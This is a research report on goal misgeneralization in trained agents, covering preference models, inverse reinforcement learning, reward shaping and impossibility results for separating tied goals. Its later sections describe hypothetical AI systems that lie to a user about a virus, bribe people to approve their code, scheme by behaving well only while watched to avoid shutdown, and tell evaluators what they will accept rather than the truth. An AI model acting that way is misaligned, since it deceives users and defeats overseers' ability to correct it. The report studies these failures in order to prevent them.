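An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it gained little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Presumably the agent trained on both already went for red things, so it could succeed in the new levels without noticing the shape.

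### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model predicts an agent's preferences between tied goals from its training history alone. It replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. A ten-by-ten matrix S, the same for all agents, sets how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning one affects the others. The value of an object to the agent is

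v = φ · S w

and the probability that an agent alone in a maze with that object reaches it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The simulated training adjusts w to raise P + τ × h(P), where h(P) measures how uncertain the outcome is and τ is a positive number that stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Each step changes w by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) × P × (1 − P) × Sᵀφ

The first factor becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal object is valuable enough. The last factor gives the direction of the change and depends only on the current goal's features. Features of an earlier goal that the new one lacks may keep their value, because no step directly lowers it.

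The effect appears in a simplified case where S leaves all features separate and equally easy to learn, and τ is 0.5, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 2. The agent starts with no preferences, and training on a red diamond raises its values for red and diamond to 1 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, the agent already values it at 1 because it is red, so training splits the remaining 1 between red and cross.

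| Value of | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A red diamond | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A red cross | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, the agent finishes its second stage preferring the red diamond to the red cross it has just learned to reach. Its reward in the second stage doesn't reveal this preference, because those mazes contain no diamonds.

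Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, comprising S, τ and a common starting value, to the agents' actual choices. With the fitted S, crosses are the easiest feature to learn. Under the fitted values, training an agent that starts with no preferences on a red cross would put about two thirds of the value on the shape, whereas training it on a red diamond would put slightly more than half on the colour. This matches the difference between the two agents described above.

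Brown and Young tested the model by measuring the gap between predicted and observed choices, where 0 would be perfect. The gap was 0.151 for the model and 0.368 for random guessing. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the best any model of this type could do. A model fitted only to single-goal agents also predicted the two-goal agents' choices much better than chance, with a gap of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for random guessing.

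A version that remembered only the latest goal did clearly worse, at 0.204, which is good evidence that early goals matter. But a version that treated both goals as if the agent had learned them at the same time scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. So the order of the stages had a small effect overall, and adding varied levels late in training may not be much worse than including them from the start. These results come from one type of network and one type of maze, with at most two stages.

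### Breaking one tie leaves the others

The yellow-line maze helps show whether variety removes proxies or only replaces them, because its designers had already ruled out one proxy by varying the line's position. Colour and shape still went together, as did the red and green that make up yellow. The starting weights and the way the objects were drawn determined which of these the agent followed, just as they would have without the variation in position.

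Variety that has nothing to do with the goal can change which proxy an agent prefers. In the first experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the mazes had varied background textures, which were unevenly spread over the three colour grids. With those textures, most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and many preferred a green line to the gem. On plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines looked much more alike. The textures never affected the reward, but they seem to have made the green grid easier to use.

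A tie left by training does harm only if the two goals call for different behavior at deployment. An agent that finds yellow lines through the green grid is fine as long as every line it meets is yellow. Varying position was therefore worthwhile because it removed one way to fail, but it did not control how the agent settled the remaining ties.

Brown and Young's model also suggests that later training can probably weaken an early goal, but only if it includes levels where pursuing that goal earns the agent less reward. When the maze includes a second object that earns nothing, the model's equation gains a term that lowers the value of that object's features, in proportion to how likely the agent is to go there. In the example above, putting red diamonds in the second-stage mazes would lower the value of diamonds. Adding new mazes with only red crosses would not be enough, however many there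 were. When the model was fitted only to agents that never saw such unrewarded objects, it predicted the results for agents that did see them about as well as it fitted the data as a whole.

### Handling a tie without more labelled levels

If designers can't build levels that separate the goals and reward the intended one, they can try to keep the agent from choosing between the goals by itself.

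#### Keeping several hypotheses

Armstrong and colleagues used unlabelled levels to work out two possible rewards for CoinRun, then either averaged them or asked a person to choose. The person sees a picture typical of a high score under each reward and picks the one that shows success. In one level where the original agent kept jumping against the end wall, the agent trained on the chosen reward went back for the coin. They describe their approach as one of a family of methods that train several models to rely on different features and then pick one.

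Asking a person to choose the goal works well when there is only one tie. With ten independent two-way ties, there would be 1,024 candidate goals, and the person would need to answer at least ten questions, each with pictures showing the difference. Averaging the rewards avoids the questions, but only makes sense when the agent can satisfy both goals, as in CoinRun, where it can take the coin and then run to the end. In the yellow-line maze, where reaching either object ends the episode, the average would make the gem and the red line equally good, and the agent might as well take whichever is closer.

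#### Asking an expert

An agent could instead hand over control when it is unsure. Researchers at CHAI trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins and let the expert choose the action whenever the agent handed over control.

They first had the agent ask when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty, which they measured in five ways. All five improved its score, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It hardly ever asked when it came across the coin, because an agent that has learned to run right is sure what to do at that point.

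Next they tried a program that detects unusual inputs, using either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did better, especially with the internal representation. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five uncertainty measures, probably because random requests also came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

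To see how much better the timing of help requests could be, the researchers trained two programs directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. This would not be possible in real use, because it requires training in the setting where the agent will be deployed. Both programs did far better than every other method. The one that saw the raw image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one, and seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where many coins happened to be.

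The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't capture the coin at all. This agrees with the finding that the coin made no difference to the critic, but some of the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues had a weak tendency to go for the coin, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold for every agent. If it is generally true, resolving a tie in favour of the proxy can also remove the information the agent would need to notice the tie. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem because their algorithm compared the images themselves. A later benchmark, *YRC-Bench* (2025), also covers agents that can take control back from the expert, but an agent would still need to recognize the right moment to hand control over.

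#### Stating the goal in words

A reward of 10 for reaching the object is the same signal whether the designers mean "reach the line" or "reach the yellow thing", while a sentence can specify which goal they mean. In general, a number carries less information about a task than a description does, so more tasks fit the same reward than fit the same description.

The agent must still learn to act on the words. If the instruction is "reach the line" in every training maze and the line is always yellow, the agent can ignore the instruction and still earn full reward. The robot models that went for the Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel had this problem. A language model that already understands the sentence has a better chance of acting on it. Most of the newer evidence comes from such models, but it concerns traits learned from example text, so it bears only indirectly on agents that learn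 from reward.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples that always combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In a simple test, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing. The model then answered in English, in capital letters. The instruction therefore determined which of the two traits the model learned. This is probably because the instruction already made the model answer in Spanish, so training had little left to change about the language, just as a maze agent that already seeks red learns little about crosses.

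Training with such an instruction may also replace one tie with another. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. The wanted trait can also weaken in ordinary use, because the training data never showed it without the instruction.

Words can also come earlier in training, as in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), where models read synthetic documents about how they should behave and why before they were fine-tuned on examples. In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, two models were fine-tuned on the same examples of preferences between cheeses. One had first read documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other had read documents that explained them by support for America. Each model generalized towards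 the value in its own documents.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a related OpenAI study, found less lasting effects. Training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI systems behaving badly made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning tasks. The effects of documents about AI behaving well did not carry over to more realistic tests. Li and colleagues tested which of two readings of the same examples a model adopts, while OpenAI tested whether the effect of the documents survives a long stretch of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's test is closer to the situation of an agent whose goal depends on reward from later training.

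## How far behaviour in many environments can pin down a goal

When two goals earn the same return in every training level, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns. More environments may distinguish the goals, since two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one maze may lead to different behaviour in the next. Whether this helps depends on who uses the environments. An observer who assumes that a trained agent has a goal can watch it in many environments to work out what that goal is. Designers can train an agent in many environments, hoping that it learns only the intended goal, but they know the reward and not what the network will end up pursuing. The observer may correctly identify the agent's goal and find that it is not the one the designers intended.

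### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer knows how the environment responds to each action, sees which actions the agent takes, and looks for a reward function under which those actions are optimal. A psychologist could study a mouse in a maze this way to find out what it values.

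Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent's behaviour in one environment can't identify its reward. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes the agent's choices. Two rewards that differ in other ways may also favour the same behaviour in one environment. No experiment can rule out the constant reward or determine the added constant or the multiplier, but a different environment can distinguish rewards that differ in other ways.

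In their example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It could be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, also gives a small reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y matters to the agent. In a further maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead, which gives some idea of how much more rewarding x is than y.

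*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much about an agent's rewards remains undetermined by its behaviour in one environment. It studies agents that get a bonus for acting randomly, so they take every action sometimes and better actions more often. An environment with 10 states (situations the agent can be in) and 4 actions has 40 rewards, one for each action in each state. The agent's action probabilities must sum to 1 in each state, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, leaving 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

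These free numbers are the values of the states, meaning how much the agent expects to earn from each state onward. For any values v that we care to choose, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × sum over next states s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state, and λ is the size of the bonus for randomness. An observer can see that the agent favours an action but can't tell whether this is because of the immediate reward or the state the action leads to.

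### Shaping: a difference that never shows

Some of this ambiguity would survive any number of environments. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following amount to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping. Take a world with three states: a start, a middle room and a goal, where the episode ends. The reward is 10 for entering the goal and 0 for any other move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potentials be 2 for the start, 6 for the middle room and 0 for the goal.

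| Move | Original reward | Added amount | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

The two reward functions look quite different. Under the shaped one, the agent seems to enjoy entering the middle room and earns less than half as much for reaching the goal. But the returns of whole paths from the start differ by the same amount every time:

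| Path | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Start, middle, goal | 9 | 7 |
| Start, middle, start, middle, goal | 7.29 | 5.29 |
| Stay at the start forever | 0 | −2 |

To see why, write out the added amounts along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with their discounts:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is −2 for every path from the start, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change.

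The calculation doesn't depend on how the environment picks the next state. If someone adds a door that leads straight from the start to the goal, that path earns 10 under the original reward and 8 under the shaped one. If the floor is slippery and moves sometimes fail, the return on each possible path is still 2 lower, so the average return is too. An observer who knows the discount factor therefore could not tell which of the two rewards the agent has, even after watching it in every world made from these states. This doesn't matter to designers, because the agent acts the same way under both.

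*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy. It also proves that, unless we know more about the environment, any change to the reward other than such shaping and positive linear changes such as rescaling may lead to a worse policy. Klassen (2016), in slides on that paper, repeats a well-known example in which researchers training an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the agent loses the reward it gained for driving towards the goal when it drives away again.

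### When the ambiguity does harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity about a reward as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most kinds of data the paper studies, including the behaviour of an optimal agent, meet this condition when the intended use is to act well in the environment that supplied the data.

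The test is much harder to pass when the environment changes. Suppose a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the agent's behaviour shows that it values a press at 5. Room A might be worth 10 and room B nothing, or the other way round. In a new building, the button always leads to room A. An agent choosing between the button and a guaranteed 7 should press the button if room A is worth 10 and take the 7 if room A is worth nothing.

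Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of data, including an agent's optimal behaviour, a reward function that fits the data perfectly in one environment can imply any rewards for actions whose effects differ in another. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do with the button. They suggest collecting data in several environments. If a second building had a button that led to room A 90 percent of the time, pressing it would be worth 9 or 1, and the observer could tell which.

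### What further environments add

Amin and Singh prove how precisely behaviour can identify a goal when an observer can build any environment from a fixed list of states. Their method has two stages.

1. Find the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the partner. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates.
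2. Measure every other state against those two. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. If it switches between the two options at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The observer finds the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of α, again for all states at once.

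The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision wanted. For 1,024 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes about ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to measure the rest, so about 27 in total determine the reward, up to its units.

The conditions are demanding, since the reward must depend only on the state and not be constant, the agent must act optimally, and the observer must see its whole policy. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that an observer can choose environments so freely. They therefore also study observers with a limited choice, and prove that always picking the environment sure to rule out the most candidate rewards works nearly as well as any strategy. They tested this limited setting on a 10-by-10 grid where the observer could only place walls. One square was worth 10,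 five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square it judged worst.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because their agents mix their actions instead of always taking the best one. The action probabilities show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, as well as which it prefers. Comparing these probabilities in two environments gives one equation for each action in each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown values, 10 for each environment. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, a condition Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

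This result is consistent with the undetectable shaping I described, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action and is the same function in both environments. In the three-state world, the action "move on" has a shaped reward of 3.4 if it always reaches the middle room. If it fails half the time, its average shaped reward is 1.6. No single reward for that state and action can equal both, so their assumption excludes this shaping.

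They also assume that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other. CoinRun violates this assumption, because the agent cannot get from an ordinary level to one with the coin halfway along. Cao and colleagues point out that behaviour gives no information about the rewards of states the agent never reaches. An observer who sees only ordinary levels therefore cannot determine the rewards in such a level, however many ordinary levels there are and however precisely the observer measures the agent's choices.

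### Two goals that training can't separate

Unlike a designer, an observer doesn't need to know the correct reward in a new environment. Brown and Young, for instance, could record which object of a pair each agent chose without deciding which choice was right, but training on those pairs would have required a reward for each choice.

Training also faces a problem that inference doesn't. An observer who can't decide between two goals can report both, but training yields one agent. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the consequence as a lemma. Write U for the goal that the training reward expresses and U′ for a rival goal. They treat each set of conditions an agent might face as a distribution over the variables in its environment, and S is the set of distributions that training includes. The lemma needs three definitions:

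- **Capability.** An agent is robustly capable on S with respect to a goal if its policy is optimal for that goal on every distribution in S.
- **Ambiguity.** Training is ambiguous between U and U′ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
- **Divergence.** U′ diverges substantially from U if there is some possible distribution on which every policy that is optimal for U′ is very bad for U.

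Suppose that a training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. Suppose also that training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′. By Lemma 1, the method may then output an agent that pursues U′ outside training. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy for U′ on every possible distribution.
2. On each training distribution, its policy is optimal for U′. Because of the ambiguity, the policy is optimal for U as well.
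3. The agent is therefore robustly capable with respect to U on everything in S, and the method may output it.
4. On a distribution where the goals diverge, which must lie outside S, its policy is optimal for U′ and very bad for U. The agent is still competent, but it pursues the wrong goal.

In CoinRun, U is getting the coin and U′ is reaching the right-hand end. Step 2 uses only half of the ambiguity condition: whatever is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this half to define a non-distinguishing level. Unlike their Theorem 1, Lemma 1 covers only agents that are perfect in training.

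The lemma follows almost directly from its definitions, so it is useful for showing which assumptions designers could try to avoid. They can remove the ambiguity by adding a distribution on which the goals diverge, or look for a method that isn't indifferent between the two agents. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if it may output either agent "for all the developers know", so the lemma gives no probability that training will go wrong. Real training is biased towards some agents, as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right shows, but designers would need to know that the bias favours the intended goal before relying on it.

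Friedl and colleagues use the lemma mainly to study systems that learn to say what their evaluator would accept instead of what they believe, but the lemma applies to any goal.

### A good model of the world fits many goals

A more hopeful argument is that an agent able to cope with every change must understand its environment, and would presumably also understand its intended purpose. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the first part. An agent whose decisions stay optimal under a large family of changes must have learned a causal model of at least everything that affects its reward. Such a model records which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when someone changes one of them. Anyone who knew the agent's policy under each change could reconstruct the model from its decisions alone.

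The reconstruction works by finding the point at which a decision flips. Suppose an agent earns 1 for taking an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It takes the umbrella when it puts the chance of rain above 50 percent. We don't know how likely it thinks rain is, so we tell it that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.2, its own estimate p satisfies

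0.2 + 0.8 × p = 0.5

so p is 0.375. Richens and Everitt do this with mixtures of changes to every variable in the environment, and recover both the strength of each influence and its direction.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers changes to the environment that the agent knows about, such as a new ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. It holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision doesn't alter that state. This excludes CoinRun, where every jump changes what comes next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and Friedl and colleagues cite a later partial extension. If the agent is nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximately right, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small.

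The theorem doesn't help us infer goals, because it takes the goal as given. In the umbrella example, we could work out p only because we knew the reward. If the agent instead earns 3 for having the umbrella in the rain, it takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25 percent, and the same switch at q = 0.2 means that p is 0.0625. The switch therefore can't distinguish an agent that expects rain fairly often from one that rarely expects it but gets a larger reward for having the umbrella when it rains. To tell them apart, we need a different change, such as a machine that always sets the weather and makes it rain with probability q. The first agent then switches at 0.5 and the second at 0.25, whatever they believe about ordinary weather.

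The theorem also defines robustness relative to a goal. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so the theorem doesn't apply to it with the coin as the goal. If the agent copes equally well with every change while pursuing the right-hand end of the level, the theorem applies with that as the goal, and the agent must have learned a model of whatever affects reaching it. We therefore can't infer from an agent's understanding of its world that it has the right goal.

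Richens and Everitt also prove that, given a correct causal model, one can work out the best policy for any goal defined on its variables. They suggest this may explain how narrow training can produce general competence. The result also means that the same knowledge of platforms, enemies and coins would serve an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end wall. Broad training can force an agent to learn how the world works, because the agent would fail without that knowledge, but it forces the agent to adopt a particular goal only where pursuing other goals would also lead to failure.

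### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even when an agent's goal is known, its past behaviour often doesn't determine what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict from training data if the agent acts optimally according to an internal model of the world. They assume the model is accurate about the effects of the agent's decisions in training. The observer can't see the model, so the question is what all models that fit the data have in common.

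Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have high blood pressure. Now doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at the high level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on every result the AI has seen:

| Internal model | Good outcomes with treatment 0 and the second drug | Good outcomes with treatment 1 and the second drug | Choice |
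|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 80 percent | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80 percent | 40 percent | Treatment 0 |

We can see why by splitting the patients into two groups. The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent who already had high blood pressure. Of these, half did well under treatment 0 (20 percent of all patients) and all did well under treatment 1 (40 percent of all patients). Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond to treatment with raised blood pressure, so all or none of them might do well under either treatment. Treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better.

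When the AI has no other information about a patient, the observer can rule out a decision if another decision does better by a large enough margin among the cases where the new condition already occurred in training. The margin must be larger than the share of cases where the condition didn't occur. Here, treatment 1 has a known advantage of 20 points and that share is 60 percent, so the observer can rule out nothing. If 90 percent of the patients had had high blood pressure, the share would have been 10 percent, and an advantage of 20 points would have been enough to rule out the other treatment.

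Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments tightens the bounds. They also prove that if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. Information about the new setting can help, but it isn't always enough. When they moved the medical AI to older patients, 90 percent of whom were known to have high blood pressure, their bounds still left both treatments possible.

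All of these bounds assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. If the agent may have learned a proxy and nothing connects the proxy to the measured outcome, the observer can't predict anything in new conditions. A known connection makes some prediction possible. For example, if the outcome the agent cares about is good at least 90 percent of the time when the measured outcome is good, treatment 1 can be at most 64 points behind treatment 0. That limit is 40 points when the goal is known and 100 when nothing is known.

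A strong correlation in training does not help if the new condition never occurred there. No original CoinRun level had the coin halfway along, so the observer has no known cases to work from, and the bound is as wide as possible.

### Which training sets are enough

These results are compatible if we distinguish the two kinds of ambiguity. Rewards that differ only by shaping or by their units have the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, so no training set can separate them or needs to. But if a rival goal would make the agent act badly somewhere, at least one situation must reveal the difference.

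Training cannot rule out the rival goal if the training set contains no such situation, however large the set is. A set that contains every possible distribution rules out every harmful rival, because two goals that agree on all distributions agree everywhere, and Lemma 1 then does not apply. In this sense, a broad enough training set determines everything about the goal that could affect behaviour.

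Training does not have to cover every situation, as long as each harmful rival goal fails in at least one that it includes. A single well-chosen level can expose many rival goals at once, as Amin and Singh's environments do. But training on such levels, like training for minimax regret, works only if designers can vary the right features and give the correct reward in each new level. Because real agents stop short of the optimum, they also need to encounter these levels often.

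"Every possible distribution" also covers only the variables that someone has included. If everything about the yellow-line maze varied except colour, seeking lines would still be indistinguishable from seeking yellow things.

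## The claim that goals stay underdetermined when perceptual features do not

The designers of the yellow-line maze could have varied the colour of the line if they had thought of it. Other features are harder to vary. An assistant whose training ended in 2018 never met a pandemic, and no agent can practise, during training, for a world in which its training is over. People who see goals as a special problem for the coverage account often have features like these in mind. Their argument has five steps:

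1. Some features of the world never change during training.
2. An agent's goal can depend on those features.
3. Two goals that differ only when those features change earn the same reward throughout training.
4. No feasible amount of variety can therefore separate them.
5. Perceptual features escape this problem, because enough varied data does settle which ones a model relies on.

If all five claims hold, broader training can fix failures of perception and skill but not of goals. The claims about fixed features hold up fairly well. The claim that no feasible variety in training can help is true of only a few features. The claim that perception avoids the problem is false as stated, though a better version is defensible.

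### A scheduler that never saw a pandemic

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before COVID-19. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goal of booking restaurants earned the same approval as the goal of booking whatever she preferred. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual place, and when she worries about getting sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

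The assistant understands the pandemic well enough to lie about it, and more knowledge of viruses would not give it the intended goal. Its goal, "book a restaurant", doesn't refer to pandemics, but it stops matching what Alice wants when one arrives. Shah and colleagues list other conditions that have stayed fixed, such as cheap clean water in developed countries and the fact that quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. They add that if many powerful AI systems are in use, a change in one such condition could make a few of them fail, and those failures could change the world further and make others fail.

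The tie between the two goals is probably less exact than the story suggests. Even before the pandemic, a call would sometimes have suited Alice better because she had a cold or her friend was abroad. Those occasions are distinguishing levels. If they made up one meeting in 50, an assistant that always booked restaurants would get 2 percent of its bookings wrong. Ordinary training can leave a loss that small uncorrected, as it did with the corner-seeking mouse. In this case the pandemic mostly made a rare situation common.

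Goals can also tie when no feature is fixed. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant watches Alice choose flights and looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that explain her choices. Alice picks the first of these three flights:

| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's true weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with other weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
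| First | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the first flight highest, because Alice's dislike of stops outweighs everything else. The wrong set rewards high prices and night flights, so the assistant would later book the flights she likes least. A single choice between two non-stop day flights at different prices would rule out the wrong weights, and the designers could offer that choice without adding a new kind of flight.

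### Features that designers can't vary in advance

An agent's abilities can also be a feature that stays fixed during training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical programming system that has learned to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code into a project. While it can do little except write code, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once it can break into financial systems, it bribes people to click. Its developers couldn't have let it practise with abilities it did not yet have, but they could have built a simulated setting in which bribery seemed to work.

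Training itself is the hardest feature to vary. Shah and colleagues compare two very knowledgeable models. The intended model does the task as its designers meant. The deceptive model has some other goal, but behaves well for now because it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two act identically throughout training, even if the reward is perfect.

More varied training affects a deceptive model differently from the CoinRun agent. An agent that runs right loses reward once training includes a moved coin, but a deceptive model would go to the coin and take it. It would do what the designers want in every distinguishing level they add, so its regret there would be zero and an adversary searching for high regret would find nothing. The minimax regret guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only levels the adversary can choose, and this model misbehaves only in levels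 it classifies as real use.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a system a schemer and gives three conditions for it. The system has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It has to care about what happens after the current episode. It also has to believe that earning reward now will give it, or other AI systems, more power later. He expects the first condition to hold by default for advanced systems that work on real tasks with access to the internet, because knowing their own situation helps them do such tasks. He is much less sure of the other two.

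Carlsmith questions whether behaving well would protect the system's goal, since training would keep adjusting its weights. He compares this to a person who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine alters their brain to make them stack better. The person might end up caring about bricks, or at least about different charities. Since almost any long-term goal would motivate the same good behaviour in training, the goal could also drift from one to another without reducing reward. A system that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

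### An evaluator that can be wrong

Varied training can fail even when the agent isn't deceptive. Friedl and colleagues study agents that answer questions when the developers can't always check the answers. For example, an agent might label pieces of code as correct or broken, with a human engineer as the evaluator. The agent earns a reward of 1 when its label matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the label it thinks is most likely to be true, while an evaluation simulator gives the label it expects the engineer to give.

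Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the engineer's most probable label differs from the most probable truth. Suppose 100 pieces of code all handle dates in the same unusual way. A subtle bug makes 80 of them fail, but the engineer misses most of these bugs and marks 90 of the 100 as correct. An agent that calls them all broken is right 80 times but earns only 10 points, while one that calls them all correct is right 20 times and earns 90.

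The theorem implies that every agent that is optimal for the training reward is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. This follows directly from the reward, because the answer that matches the engineer scores best and is not the answer the agent believes. The theorem assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change the facts in question, and it relies on Richens and Everitt's result that optimal agents have accurate models of the world.

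Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer judged the same code correctly nine times out of ten, with random errors, about 74 of the 100 pieces would get the label "broken". "Broken" would still be the best answer for both an honest agent and a simulator.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that never errs in training but does err elsewhere. If that evaluator is an engineer reviewing code, rewarding an agent for telling the truth and rewarding it for agreeing with the engineer are equivalent on all the training data. By the paper's general lemma on tied goals, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may then produce one that simulates the engineer's judgment. That agent would label easy code correctly but approve subtle bugs that the engineer would miss.

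In this report's terms, Theorem 5.1 concerns a wrongly specified reward and only Theorem 5.2 concerns goal misgeneralization. Together they show why it is hard to fix the problem by widening the data. If the developers use only code that the engineer can judge, the right and wrong goals still fit the data equally well, and adding code that the engineer predictably misjudges makes the wrong goal fit better. The developers need better labels, for instance from bugs they planted themselves. Even then, the goal "give the label that the developers will have on file" would fit the training data as well as honesty does.

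The theorems apply to methods that judge the agent only by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, might provide a different kind of feedback. Theorem 5.2 and the lemma behind it also do not rule out a method with an inductive bias towards honesty.

### Image models have ties too

Labelling code is a classification task, like naming the animal in a photo. A photo classifier that learns from people's labels could also learn to predict what people would call the animal rather than what it is. The two theorems therefore give no reason to think that perception avoids the problem.

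There is plenty of evidence that perceptual features can be underdetermined too. Shah and colleagues collect cases from medical imaging and elsewhere. One classifier of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A pneumonia classifier was more likely to find the disease in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were sicker. Another system learned to recognise snow instead of wolves because its developers had deliberately used only pictures of wolves in snow.

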